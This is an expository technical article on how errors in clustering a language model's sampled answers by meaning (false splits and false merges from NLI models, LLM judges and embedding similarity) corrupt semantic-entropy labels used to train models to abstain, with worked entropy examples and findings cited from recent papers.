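# How errors in grouping sampled answers by meaning corrupt the labels used to train abstention

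## How sampled answers become "known" and "unknown" labels

Refusal tuning trains a language model to answer some questions and to say "I don't know" to others. It is a response to hallucination, the tendency of these models to state false facts as fluently as true ones. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) traced part of the problem to ordinary training data, in which an answer follows every question. Because this data contains no admissions of ignorance, the model doesn't learn to make them and guesses instead. In refusal tuning, developers fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, on a fairly small set of questions, some paired with answers and the rest with refusals.

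The hard part is deciding which questions the model should answer and which it should decline. One model may reliably answer a question that another cannot, and no reference work lists what a given model knows. Developers therefore need a rule that labels every training question "known" or "unknown" for the model they are training. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow these labels, even when they are wrong.

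### Labels from correctness and labels from agreement

R-Tuning has the model answer each training question once, then labels the question known if the answer matches the dataset's reference answer and unknown if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues kept the reference answer as the training target in both cases and appended "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to it. They also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which several later methods adopted as their standard form.

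This rule measures correctness directly, but it needs a reference answer for every question, and a single answer from the model is weak evidence of what it knows. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) note in *Purging the Gray Zone* that lucky guesses put questions among the known ones, and that formatting failures can make a model appear not to know something it knows.

Zhang and colleagues also described an unsupervised version, R-Tuning-U, which labels questions by how much the model's answers agree. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word; near zero, the model gives almost the same text every time.) The entropy of the ten answers measures their spread. It is zero when all ten are the same and grows as they scatter over more alternatives. Zhang and colleagues ranked the questions by entropy and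 treated the most uncertain half as unknown.

Splitting the questions in half by entropy fixes the number of unknown labels in advance, regardless of the model's knowledge. A more serious weakness is that the entropy is computed over strings, so "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" count as different answers. A model that always answers Paris can therefore have high entropy merely because its wording varies. This usually does little damage with one-word answers, but when answers are whole sentences, nearly every sample may be a new string, and the score then measures style more than knowledge.

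Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) had already proposed a solution in *Semantic Uncertainty*, though they wanted to predict which of a model's answers were wrong. Their measure, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the resulting clusters. In October 2024, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues used it to label questions for refusal tuning in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*.

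### From ten answers to a training target

Tjandra and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, and 2,000 training questions from each of four question-answering datasets. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the datasets, so the model had to answer from memory. It answered in a few words in one set of runs and in full sentences in another.

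For each question, the model first gives a "standard response" at temperature 0.1, which is close to its single most likely answer. It then answers the question ten more times at temperature 1.0. These ten answers are used only to measure agreement, not as training targets.

Next, a clusterer sorts the ten answers by meaning. Tjandra and colleagues tried two: a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and a larger general language model with a prompt asking for the same judgement. Two answers share a cluster if each entails the other, meaning that the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other in the context of the question. Only the cluster sizes matter after that. The semantic entropy is

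SE = −Σ (|C|/M) ln(|C|/M)

where the sum runs over the clusters, |C| is the number of answers in a cluster and M is the number of samples, here ten. This is the discrete form of the measure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced it for models that do not expose the probabilities of their own outputs. Kuhn and colleagues had weighted each cluster by those probabilities; Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting performs about as well. Counting does make the score jumpy. Ten answers can fall into only 42 patterns of cluster sizes, from one cluster of ten (entropy 0) to ten clusters of one (entropy ln 10, or about 2.30).

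The last step compares the entropy with a threshold, τ. If the entropy is above τ, the question is unknown and its training target becomes "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the question is known and the target is the model's own standard response, true or false. No reference answer enters at this point. Reference answers do enter in the choice of τ, because Tjandra and colleagues trained a separate model at each of nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 and kept the threshold whose model scored best on held-out questions with known answers. The procedure is thus label-free in marking individual questions and not in setting the bar for them. (Their comparison runs of R-Tuning-U used the same nine thresholds instead of the original cut at the half.)

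Those thresholds label questions very differently. At 0.25, a question is known only if all ten answers agree, since one differing answer raises the entropy to 0.33. At 2.25, a question is known unless all ten answers differ from one another.

An example of Kuhn and colleagues, turned into ten samples, shows how much the grouping matters. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once. A correct grouping has a cluster of nine and a cluster of one:

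SE = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Grouping by exact string gives clusters of five, four and one:

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94

Both calculations use the same ten answers, but for any τ from 0.33 up to 0.94, the question is labeled known under the correct grouping and unknown under the string grouping. Fine-tuning on the "unknown" label would teach the model to say that it does not know the capital of France, even though nine of its ten answers were right.

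### False splits, false merges and label flips

Separating "Paris" from "It's Paris" is a false split: the clusterer puts answers with the same meaning in different clusters. A false merge is the opposite error, in which answers with different meanings share a cluster, as if "London" had gone in with "Paris". A false split always raises the entropy and a false merge always lowers it. If a cluster breaks into two parts that hold fractions p and q of all the samples, the entropy rises by exactly

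(p + q) · h(p/(p + q)), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

and merging the same two parts lowers it by the same amount. In the Paris example p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, which gives 0.62, the whole distance between the two results above. Errors in large clusters therefore weigh most. Breaking a unanimous ten into five and five moves the entropy from 0 to 0.69, whereas breaking up a mere pair of matching answers adds only 0.14.

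A shift in entropy changes a question's label only if it moves the question across the threshold τ. This is a label flip, where the known or unknown label differs from the one a correct clustering of the same samples would give. The same ten answers get the following labels at three thresholds.

| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Entropy | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9, 1 | 0.33 | unknown | known | known |
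| False split: "Paris" apart from "It's Paris" | 5, 4, 1 | 0.94 | unknown | unknown (flip) | known |
| False merge: "London" in with "Paris" | 10 | 0 | known (flip) | known | known |

At the strictest threshold the false split doesn't change the label, because the one stray "London" had already made the question unknown. At 0.5 only the false split flips the label, and at 1.0 neither error does. A clusterer with a fixed error rate can therefore corrupt many labels at one threshold and few at another. False splits alone can only turn known questions into unknown ones, and false merges alone can only do the reverse, but a question with both kinds of error may still get the right label because the errors cancel. Under the original R-Tuning-U rule, a question that wrongly rises into the uncertain half also pushes another one out, so a clustering error on one question can change the label of another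 whose answers were clustered perfectly.

The definition holds the samples fixed to separate clustering errors from sampling noise. If the model had answered ten more times, "London" might have appeared three times or not at all, and the label might have changed without any mistake by the clusterer. The definition also assumes that a correct grouping exists. One clearly exists for answers about the capital of France, but whether a year and a full date belong in the same group depends on what the question asks for.

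### When the model agrees with itself and is wrong

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, says "Sydney" all ten times, and its standard response is also "Sydney". A perfect clusterer finds one cluster, so the entropy is zero and the question is labeled known. Fine-tuning then trains the model to keep saying "Sydney". This is a bad label for anyone who wants an honest model, but it is not a label flip, because it comes from the assumption that agreement is a sign of knowledge and not from a clustering error.

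Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that work based on sampling usually assumes that how often a model produces an answer equals its degree of belief in that answer. Nothing guarantees this, since the variation between samples comes from the random choice of words. Even when frequency and belief match, a firm belief can be false.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. They stated that their method does not help with errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* has an example of such an error, discussed next.

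The question in that 2025 paper was "What is a third divided by a half?" The model treated "a third" as 3 and calculated 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, while the reference answer is two-thirds. The semantic entropy over its samples was 0.0. The paper also lists a subtler case, in which the low-temperature answer is wrong but the samples at temperature 1.0 are correct. Tjandra and colleagues keep the standard response separate from the ten samples, so their pipeline would label such a question "known" and use a wrong answer as its target.

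Consistent errors are not rare. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Tjandra and colleagues tuned. On SQuAD, all ten answers were identical for about 12% of the hallucinations. A clusterer cannot misgroup identical answers. The 12% figure excludes errors that the model repeated in different words.

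Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, also counted those errors, calling an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and fifteen further samples all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on a set of science questions. Other errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. The researchers also measured how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones, using AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one (0.5 is guessing). AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent errors and only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. These low scores follow almost from the definition, since errors chosen for their agreement have next to no entropy. The trend with size is more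 informative, because it means that an agreement rule marks a growing share of the remaining errors as known.

The same weakness appears, without any such selection, on questions that invite popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of such questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a mean semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The gap is small, and the AUROC is only 0.58.

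Labels can still be wrong without a clusterer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) labelled questions by the average log-probability that a model assigns to the words of a single answer, with no sampling or clustering. Of all items, 36% were wrong answers given with too much confidence for the signal to flag, and the method kept such answers as training targets. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) rewarded a model for expressing confidence when its answer fell in a large cluster. It added a separate reward for matching the reference answer, so that the model would not benefit from repeating one wrong answer. This second reward requires reference answers, which labelling by agreement was meant to make unnecessary.

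The two kinds of fault can offset each other. If a clusterer wrongly separates "Sydney" from "It's Sydney", the entropy may rise above τ, and the question is then labeled unknown. This counts as a label flip, but "I don't know the answer" is a better training target than the wrong answer "Sydney". A count of label flips therefore measures the clusterer's errors, and finding how many training targets are false requires comparing them with reference answers.

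## How a clusterer decides that two answers mean the same

Most clusterers sort the ten answers into groups by comparing two at a time. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) list three ways to compare a pair: use an NLI model to check whether each answer entails the other, ask an LLM judge whether the two mean the same, or measure the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content of a text). The NLI method came first in work on semantic entropy, and later clusterers keep much of its design.

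### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but the second statement does not entail the first because it leaves out the day and month. When two statements entail each other, neither adds anything to the other, and Kuhn and colleagues treat them as having the same meaning, a test known as bidirectional entailment.

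Sampled answers are often fragments such as "Paris.", which makes no claim on its own and so can't entail "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer. Their NLI model receives "What is the capital of France? Paris.", then a separator, then "What is the capital of France? The capital of France is Paris." They then run the model again with the two texts swapped, and count the answers as equivalent only if both runs return entailment. The model was DeBERTa-large, which its developers had fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with inference labels. In a hand check, more than 92% of its classifications were right.

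Including the question clearly makes sense logically, but a particular model may not make good use of it. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, clustered three vision-language models' answers to questions about medical images, with and without the question attached. They recommend attaching the question to bare labels such as "polyp" and leaving it off longer answers, where it acts as a long shared prefix and makes all the texts look alike.

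Their own figures, however, give no general rule for when including the question helps. With bare labels and an NLI model, semantic entropy detected hallucinations slightly better without the question in four of six combinations of model and dataset, and no difference exceeded 0.033 in AUROC. With embeddings, adding the question lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score from 0.778 to 0.651 on radiology images but raised it from 0.768 to 0.781 on endoscopy images. These scores measure hallucination detection, so they are only indirect evidence about the grouping.

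### From pairs to clusters

Kuhn and colleagues' procedure takes the answers in the order the model produced them. The first answer starts a cluster. The procedure compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster and adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other. If an answer matches no existing cluster, it starts a new one.

Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair takes two runs of the NLI model, so the worst case is 90 runs, reached only when all ten answers differ in meaning. If all ten agree, the procedure needs nine comparisons, or 18 runs. The order of the answers also affects the count. With nine answers of "Paris" and one of "London", the procedure makes nine comparisons if "London" comes last and 17 if it comes first, because every "Paris" is then compared with "London" before it is compared with another "Paris".

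In practice the number of runs usually stays well below the maximum. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.89 clusters among ten answers when the model had answered the question correctly and 3.89 when it had not. Still, Tjandra and colleagues took 2,000 training questions from each dataset, which could require up to 180,000 runs per dataset. That matters more when a large language model does the judging. In a blog post about their method, Farquhar and colleagues advise that about five samples are plenty, which would require at most 20 runs per question.

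A clusterer can safely compare a new answer with only one member of each cluster if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Farquhar and colleagues give this as their reason for checking a single member, and they arbitrarily pick the first. True mutual entailment is transitive, but an NLI model's verdicts may not be, since the model can classify A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but not A and C. The verdicts then don't determine a single correct set of clusters, and the result can depend on which answer came first.

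Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They add that it caused no noticeable problem, but they judged this by reading the outputs and did not measure a rate. Their formal definition is also stricter than their procedure, because it requires every pair within a cluster to be equivalent. A cluster of ten has 45 pairs, and the procedure checks nine of them.

Gautam and colleagues' NLI clusterer instead compares every pair of answers, links those that entail each other, and merges all answers connected by a chain of links. The order of the answers no longer affects the clusters, and an answer stays in its cluster even if the model misses some of its links, as long as one remains. But one false link between two clusters is enough to merge them.

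Suppose ten answers form two correct clusters of five. There are 25 pairs with one answer from each cluster. If the NLI model wrongly accepted each of these pairs with a probability of 2%, independently, the chance of at least one false link would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. A single false link takes the entropy from 0.69 to 0. Under the first-member check, a single mistake of this kind moves one answer and changes the entropy by only 0.02. (Real mistakes are not independent. An NLI model gives identical strings identical verdicts, so a mistake about one "London" applies to every copy of it.)

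LM-Polygraph, open-source software for estimating uncertainty in language models, compares sampled answers in one module and groups them in another. `lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_matrix` fills a matrix with DeBERTa's NLI results for the samples, and `lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_classes` uses such a matrix to sort the samples into classes. A developer can therefore change the grouping rule without rerunning the NLI model.

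### Strict and relaxed rules

Kuhn and colleagues, Gautam and colleagues, and Tjandra and colleagues all treat two answers as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues follow the same rule for ordinary question answering but relax it in an experiment on biographies.

In that experiment, GPT-4 wrote short biographies, which the researchers split into factual claims. For each claim they generated questions that the claim might answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and clustered those answers together with the original claim. They used DeBERTa for the clustering, although it missed somewhat more true entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. To compensate, they counted two texts as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

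The two rules treat the possible pairs of verdicts as follows. The examples answer a question about when something was launched.

| Verdicts in the two directions | Example | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment and entailment | "1998" and "In 1998" | same cluster | same cluster |
| Entailment and neutral | "1 October 1998" and "1998" | separate | same cluster |
| Neutral and neutral | "In October" and "In 1998" | separate | separate |
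| Contradiction in either direction | "1 October 1998" and "5 October 1998" | separate | separate |

The rules differ only when the classifier returns entailment in one direction and neutral in the other. This result is correct when one answer contains more information than the other, but the classifier can also return it by mistake when two answers are equivalent and it misses the entailment in one direction. The relaxed rule groups the answers together in both cases, so it corrects these mistakes but also merges answers that differ in content.

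The strict rule produces more false splits, and the relaxed rule produces more false merges. Suppose a classifier recognises a true entailment 95% of the time, independently in each direction, and otherwise returns neutral. The strict rule then joins two paraphrases with probability 0.95², or about 90%, and the relaxed rule with probability 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. Now suppose that for two answers that are neutral in both directions, the classifier wrongly returns entailment 5% of the time in each. The strict rule merges them with probability 0.05², or 0.25%, and the relaxed rule with probability 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. A developer who relaxes the rule to reduce false splits therefore needs a classifier that rarely returns entailment where there is none.

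Relaxing the rule also makes the clusters depend on the order of the answers, even with a perfect classifier. Farquhar and colleagues give the example "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" Suppose the model answers "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 October 1998". The year is compatible with both full dates, but the full dates contradict each other, so the relaxed rule is not transitive. If "1998" comes first, both full dates match it and all three answers form one cluster. If a full date comes first, "1998" joins it and the other full date forms its own cluster.

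The order of ten sampled answers can determine the label. Suppose the model answers "1 October 1998" six times, "1998" three times and "5 October 1998" once. Every order is equally likely, and under the relaxed rule the result depends only on which answer comes first.

| First answer | Chance | Cluster sizes | Entropy | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1998" | 30% | 10 | 0 | known | known |
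| "1 October 1998" | 60% | 9, 1 | 0.33 | unknown | known |
| "5 October 1998" | 10% | 6, 4 | 0.67 | unknown | unknown |

The strict rule gives clusters of six, three and one in every order, with an entropy of 0.90, so the question counts as unknown at both thresholds. That label may still be wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues ran strict clustering on this question, it separated the year from the full date and marked the answer as a likely hallucination, but they judged that the distinction probably didn't matter there. Merging along chains, as Gautam and colleagues do, would also remove the dependence on order, but under the relaxed rule it would put the two contradictory dates in one cluster because each has a link to "1998".

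The table assumes that an answer joins the first cluster it matches. Implementations can differ here because under true transitivity no answer could match two clusters. The code that Tjandra and colleagues print has errors that would keep it from running, so it can't be exactly what they used. With those errors corrected, an answer can move from an earlier cluster to a later one. In the middle row of the table, every "1998" that came after "5 October 1998" would then move to that answer's cluster, and the cluster sizes could range from nine and one to six and four. Two developers who both report "semantic entropy with the relaxed rule" could therefore assign different labels to the same samples in the same order.

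In the biography experiment, GPT-4 often declined to answer. Ten refusals that mean the same thing would form one cluster with zero entropy, the same score as ten matching factual answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown". Matching refusals do less harm in refusal tuning. A question that the model always declines would be labelled known, but the training target would be the model's own standard response, which is most likely a refusal too.

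### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can replace the NLI model without changing the rest of the procedure. Farquhar and colleagues give the judge the question and two possible answers, then ask, "Does Possible Answer 1 semantically entail Possible Answer 2?" The judge must reply with entailment, contradiction or neutral. Each prompt covers only one direction, so a full comparison still takes two calls. For question answering, they settled on GPT-3.5, which agreed well with human raters.

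Their prompt contains no definition of entailment and no examples, so the judge has to work out for itself how much a difference in detail should matter. Tjandra and colleagues, who used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as their judge, added six worked examples. These examples set several conventions:

- **Truth is irrelevant.** One question asks which wife of Henry VIII had already married twice before. Both sample answers name Anne Boleyn, which is wrong (it was Catherine Parr), and the verdict is still entailment.
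- **Sentence form is irrelevant.** In the same example, "Anne Boleyn is the wife of Henry VIII" entails "Anne Boleyn is the answer".
- **Different names contradict each other.** "Queensland" and "Western Australia" are contradictory answers to a question about the most northerly part of mainland Australia.
- **A short answer does not entail a longer list.** Asked whom Simple Simon met on his way to the fair, one answer gives a pie-man and the other gives a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. From the short answer to the list, the verdict is neutral.
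- **A longer answer can entail part of itself.** "It is in Queensland, in Western Australia" entails "Queensland", even though the longer answer is incoherent.

The pie-man example has the most direct effect on clusters. Under the strict rule, a neutral verdict in either direction is enough to separate two answers, so a judge that follows the example will split a bare answer from any answer that adds to it. This is sensible when the additions are invented, as the horse, cow and fox are here, but it also makes a model look uncertain if it always names the pie-man and only sometimes adds other characters. The relaxed rule would merge the two answers despite the neutral verdict, because the list entails that Simon met a pie-man. The effect of a prompt's examples therefore can't be predicted without knowing the rule that combines the verdicts.

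None of the six examples shows the same pair in both directions. One shows that the longer Queensland answer entails the shorter one, but none shows the reverse, in which "Queensland" does not entail "in Western Australia". If the judge returned entailment both ways, the two answers would share a cluster.

A judge can also group the whole list of answers in one call. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) did this with GPT-5-mini while studying how mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion affect a model's confidence on medical questions. They instructed the judge to group answers that express the same core clinical idea, even if they differ in wording or level of detail. The judge had to return numbered clusters, with each answer in exactly one.

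Clustering all the answers in one call replaces as many as 90 pairwise calls, and the output is always a proper set of clusters, with no conflicting pairwise verdicts to reconcile. But the underlying conflict remains. The prompt tells the judge to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. Ceftriaxone and cefotaxime are different drugs in the same class, third-generation cephalosporins. If the samples include both drugs and the name of the class, the instructions give conflicting groupings, much as the relaxed rule does with "1998" and the two full dates. The judge has to choose one grouping, and a fixed output format does not guarantee that it would choose the same one if the answers came in another order.

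Testoni and Calixto accept that several groupings can be valid and argue that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. Their argument is easier to defend for comparing average confidence across many questions, which was their purpose, than for refusal tuning. If two reasonable groupings of the same answers have entropies on either side of τ, the choice between them determines whether the model is trained to answer or to refuse.

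They also inspected 50 clusters by hand to confirm that the answers within each were similar. This check can reveal false merges but not false splits, because the evidence for a false split is a matching answer in another cluster. To catch both errors, a reviewer has to compare all the answers to a question.

### Embedding similarity with a cut-off

The cheapest clusterers make no judgement about entailment. In the embedding version of Gautam and colleagues' method, a sentence encoder turns each answer into a vector of length one. The cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as their similarity, with 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The clusterer links two answers if their similarity reaches a cut-off, and connected answers form a cluster. (The method can also link each answer to its nearest neighbours.)

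Embedding clustering saves computation mostly by running the encoder once per answer instead of running an NLI model on every pair. In their main experiments, Gautam and colleagues clustered 21 answers per question: one at low temperature, ten at high temperature, and ten from distorted copies of the image. For 21 answers, NLI clustering can require 420 model runs, while embedding clustering requires 21 encoder runs and some quick arithmetic.

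However, a similarity score is the same whichever answer comes first, so it can't show that "1998" is a less precise version of "1 October 1998". It also doesn't mark contradictions separately. The same cut-off has to handle paraphrases, differences in precision and rival answers. Raising it produces more splits, and lowering it produces more merges.

Similarity above a cut-off is not transitive either. If A and C each have a similarity of exactly c to B, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 2c² − 1, which is 0.62 for a cut-off of 0.90. A chain of two links can therefore put answers in one cluster that the clusterer would not link directly, and longer chains can join answers that are even less similar.

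Choosing the cut-off, like choosing τ, reintroduces a reliance on reference answers. Gautam and colleagues searched between 0.80 and 0.99 for the value that best separated hallucinated answers from sound ones. A language model had labelled the answers as hallucinated or sound by comparing each one with a reference.

When the models answered in one sentence, semantic entropy detected hallucinations better with NLI clusters than with embedding clusters in all twelve comparisons, even with a tuned cut-off for the embeddings. The comparisons covered three models and two datasets, with and without the question. When the models answered with bare labels, embeddings did better in seven of twelve. A few of the gaps are only 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC, which Gautam and colleagues treat as possible noise, but the contrast suggests that a clusterer chosen on short answers may be a poor choice for long ones.

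## Errors of form: paraphrases, answer length, number formats and code

A model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* may reply "Charles Darwin" or "The book's author was Charles Darwin". Asked how many metres are in a kilometre, it may reply "1,000" or "one thousand". The two answers to each question clearly mean the same thing, but a clusterer can still put them in separate groups, because it compares texts and is affected by differences in length, notation or syntax.

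Errors of form can change the entropy a lot because they affect many answers at once. A model usually writes an answer in a few habitual ways, and a clusterer that fails to match two of them separates every answer in one form from every answer in the other. Suppose a model answers "0.5" five times, "1/2" four times and "50%" once. A clusterer that groups answers by notation raises the entropy from 0 to 0.94, which changes the label from known to unknown at the three lowest of the nine thresholds that Tjandra and colleagues tried.

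### Answer length and shared wording

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the components that clusterers use to compare answers. They built pairs from a language model's answers to questions in NQ-Open, a dataset of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Some pairs give the same answer in different forms, and others give contradictory answers in nearly the same words.

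| Component | Pair of answers | Do they agree? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | Shortest and longest correct answer to a question | yes | 0.29 |
| NLI model | Correct sentence and the dataset's reference answer | yes | 0.27 |
| Sentence encoder | Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | no | 0.91 |
| The answering model's hidden states | Correct and incorrect answer with the same last four words | no | 0.87 |

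The NLI scores are entailment probabilities, averaged over both directions in the length test. The other two scores are cosine similarities. The hidden-state test has 491 pairs and the others have 1,000 each.

For the length test, Hoche and colleagues sampled twenty answers per question, discarded the incorrect ones and paired the shortest remaining answer with the longest. In their example, the short answer is "Charles Darwin." and the long one is "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859." The long answer adds a date, so the two differ in content as well as form. The short answer does not entail the long one, and an NLI model that returns neutral in that direction is right.

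Extra detail can't explain the whole result, though. The probabilities for the two directions average 0.29, so they add up to 0.58. Even if the probability that the short answers entail the long ones were zero, the probability that the long answers entail the short ones, which they plainly do, could average no more than 0.58. The relaxed rule, which needs entailment in only one direction, would therefore probably still separate many of these pairs.

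The likely cause is the training data. NLI models such as DeBERTa learn from MNLI, whose texts are mostly complete sentences written by people, so a bare "Charles Darwin." is unlike most of their training examples. MNLI's labels are also directional, so the models learn to return neutral whenever the second text contains something that the first does not. This is correct for entailment, but it makes the models sensitive even to added words that don't affect the answer.

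The test with reference answers isolates the first of these causes better, because it typically pairs a plain sentence with a name, such as "The capital of France is Paris." and "Paris". The mean score was just as low. This is a grading task, since one text in each pair comes from the dataset, but it resembles clustering when a model's ten samples mix bare names with full sentences. Tjandra and colleagues collected short answers and full sentences in separate runs, which should make such mixtures less common.

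Neither average gives the share of pairs that a clusterer would separate, and the length test picks the most unequal pair out of twenty answers, so ordinary pairs should do better. But the errors are common enough to hurt semantic entropy in practice. When Hoche and colleagues let three text-only models answer at any length, the counting form of semantic entropy with NLI clusters had a mean AUROC of 0.49 on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, which is no better than guessing. Replacing only the NLI comparison with an encoder trained to recognise matching answers raised the mean AUROC to 0.72.

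Length can cause grouping errors even in answers much shorter than a paragraph. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) asked models to answer as briefly as possible. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini, both from 2024, averaged 4.1 and 4.9 words, against 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B. On the SQuAD dataset, the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a question had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of NLI clusters. Some of this correlation may reflect real disagreement, since a hard question can produce answers that are both longer and more varied. But if every answer lands in its own cluster, all nine of Tjandra and colleagues' thresholds label the question unknown.

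Paraphrases of similar length are safer, but few are exact. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives two sentences as an example of the same information in different syntax: one calls rhinoviruses the "predominant cause" of the common cold, and the other states that they cause it. Read strictly, the first allows for other causes and the second doesn't mention them. An NLI model that picks up this difference will split the pair, although both sentences give the same answer to "What causes the common cold?" With NLI models, paraphrase and length mainly cause false splits, which mislabel known questions as unknown.

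Sentence encoders tend to make the opposite error. For the third test, Hoche and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite correct answers so that only the key fact changed. For example, Charles Darwin became Alfred Wallace, while the title, the date and the sentence structure stayed the same. The encoder gave these contradictory pairs a mean similarity of 0.91. General-purpose encoders learn to give similar vectors to texts with similar overall content, and the answers in each pair shared almost all of their content. The encoder also did not use the question, so it had no basis for weighting the author's name more heavily than the date.

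A better cut-off would not solve this. The same encoder gave the correct sentences and their reference answers a mean similarity of 0.36, so contradictory answers with shared wording scored much higher than matching answers in different forms. The cut-off of 0.95 that Abdaljalil and colleagues use would separate the average pair of either kind. Any cut-off low enough to join the average matching pair would also join the average contradictory pair.

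Some methods skip the separate encoder and compare hidden states, the internal vectors of the model that wrote the answers. Hoche and colleagues read these vectors at the last word of each answer. In one of their pairs, one answer gives Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and the other gives Jack Nicholson, but both end with "played the role in the film." Because a language model learns to predict the next word, and the words after "in the film." hardly depend on the actor named, the vectors reflect the shared ending more than the name. Natural pairs like this are rare (the researchers found only 491), so the score of 0.87 describes an unfavourable case.

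A model that answers in full sentences often repeats the wording of the question. If it is asked who wrote a book, ten sampled guesses may then differ only in the author's name, and a clusterer that responds mainly to shared wording would group them together. Because of this false merge, the question is labeled known, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to state one of its guesses as fact.

### Numbers, units and dates

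Numerical answers give a clustering method little wording to compare. A method that relies on surface similarity will tend to separate "1,000" from "one thousand", which have no characters in common, and to group "1,000 men" with "1,100 men", which differ by one digit.

Early NLI models handled quantities poorly. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tested nine of them on sentence pairs whose labels depend on quantities, drawn from news articles, Reddit headlines and arithmetic problems. In one pair, a model has to work out that suspects aged 16 and 17 are "two teen suspects". On average, the nine models did no better than always guessing the most common label, and the researchers concluded that most of them relied on lexical cues. A simple system that handled quantities symbolically beat the best NLI model by 24.2% on the numerical tests but did 8.1% worse on verbal reasoning.

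These models are older than DeBERTa, and many of the pairs require arithmetic or comparisons, which are harder than recognising that two notations stand for the same number. The result shows that training on sentence pairs did not teach these models to handle quantities, but it doesn't give an error rate for current clusterers.

More recent figures come from graders (usually called verifiers in papers on mathematical training), which compare a model's answer with a reference answer. Graders and clusterers both determine whether two answers are equivalent, so a notation that causes errors in one can cause errors in the other. The two are most alike when the clusterer uses string matching or rules.

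Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 mathematical answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, and checked whether four widely used rule-based graders accepted the results. The graders' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Each configuration accepts a particular set of notations, and papers seldom report which one they used.

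Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation were the most frequent cause, accounting for 93.0% of failures in one configuration of the Math-Verify library and 74.1% in the other. A trailing full stop was often enough to cause a failure. Conversions between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, caused rejection in 25.4% of cases for one grader and 19.1% for another. Acceptance of scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the grader, though Xin counts this as a difference in what each program is designed to handle, not as a defect.

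One grader returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, mostly because it could not parse them, but it judged all the others correctly. A clusterer with this fault would need a rule for handling failed comparisons. If it treated them as mismatches, each one would produce a false split.

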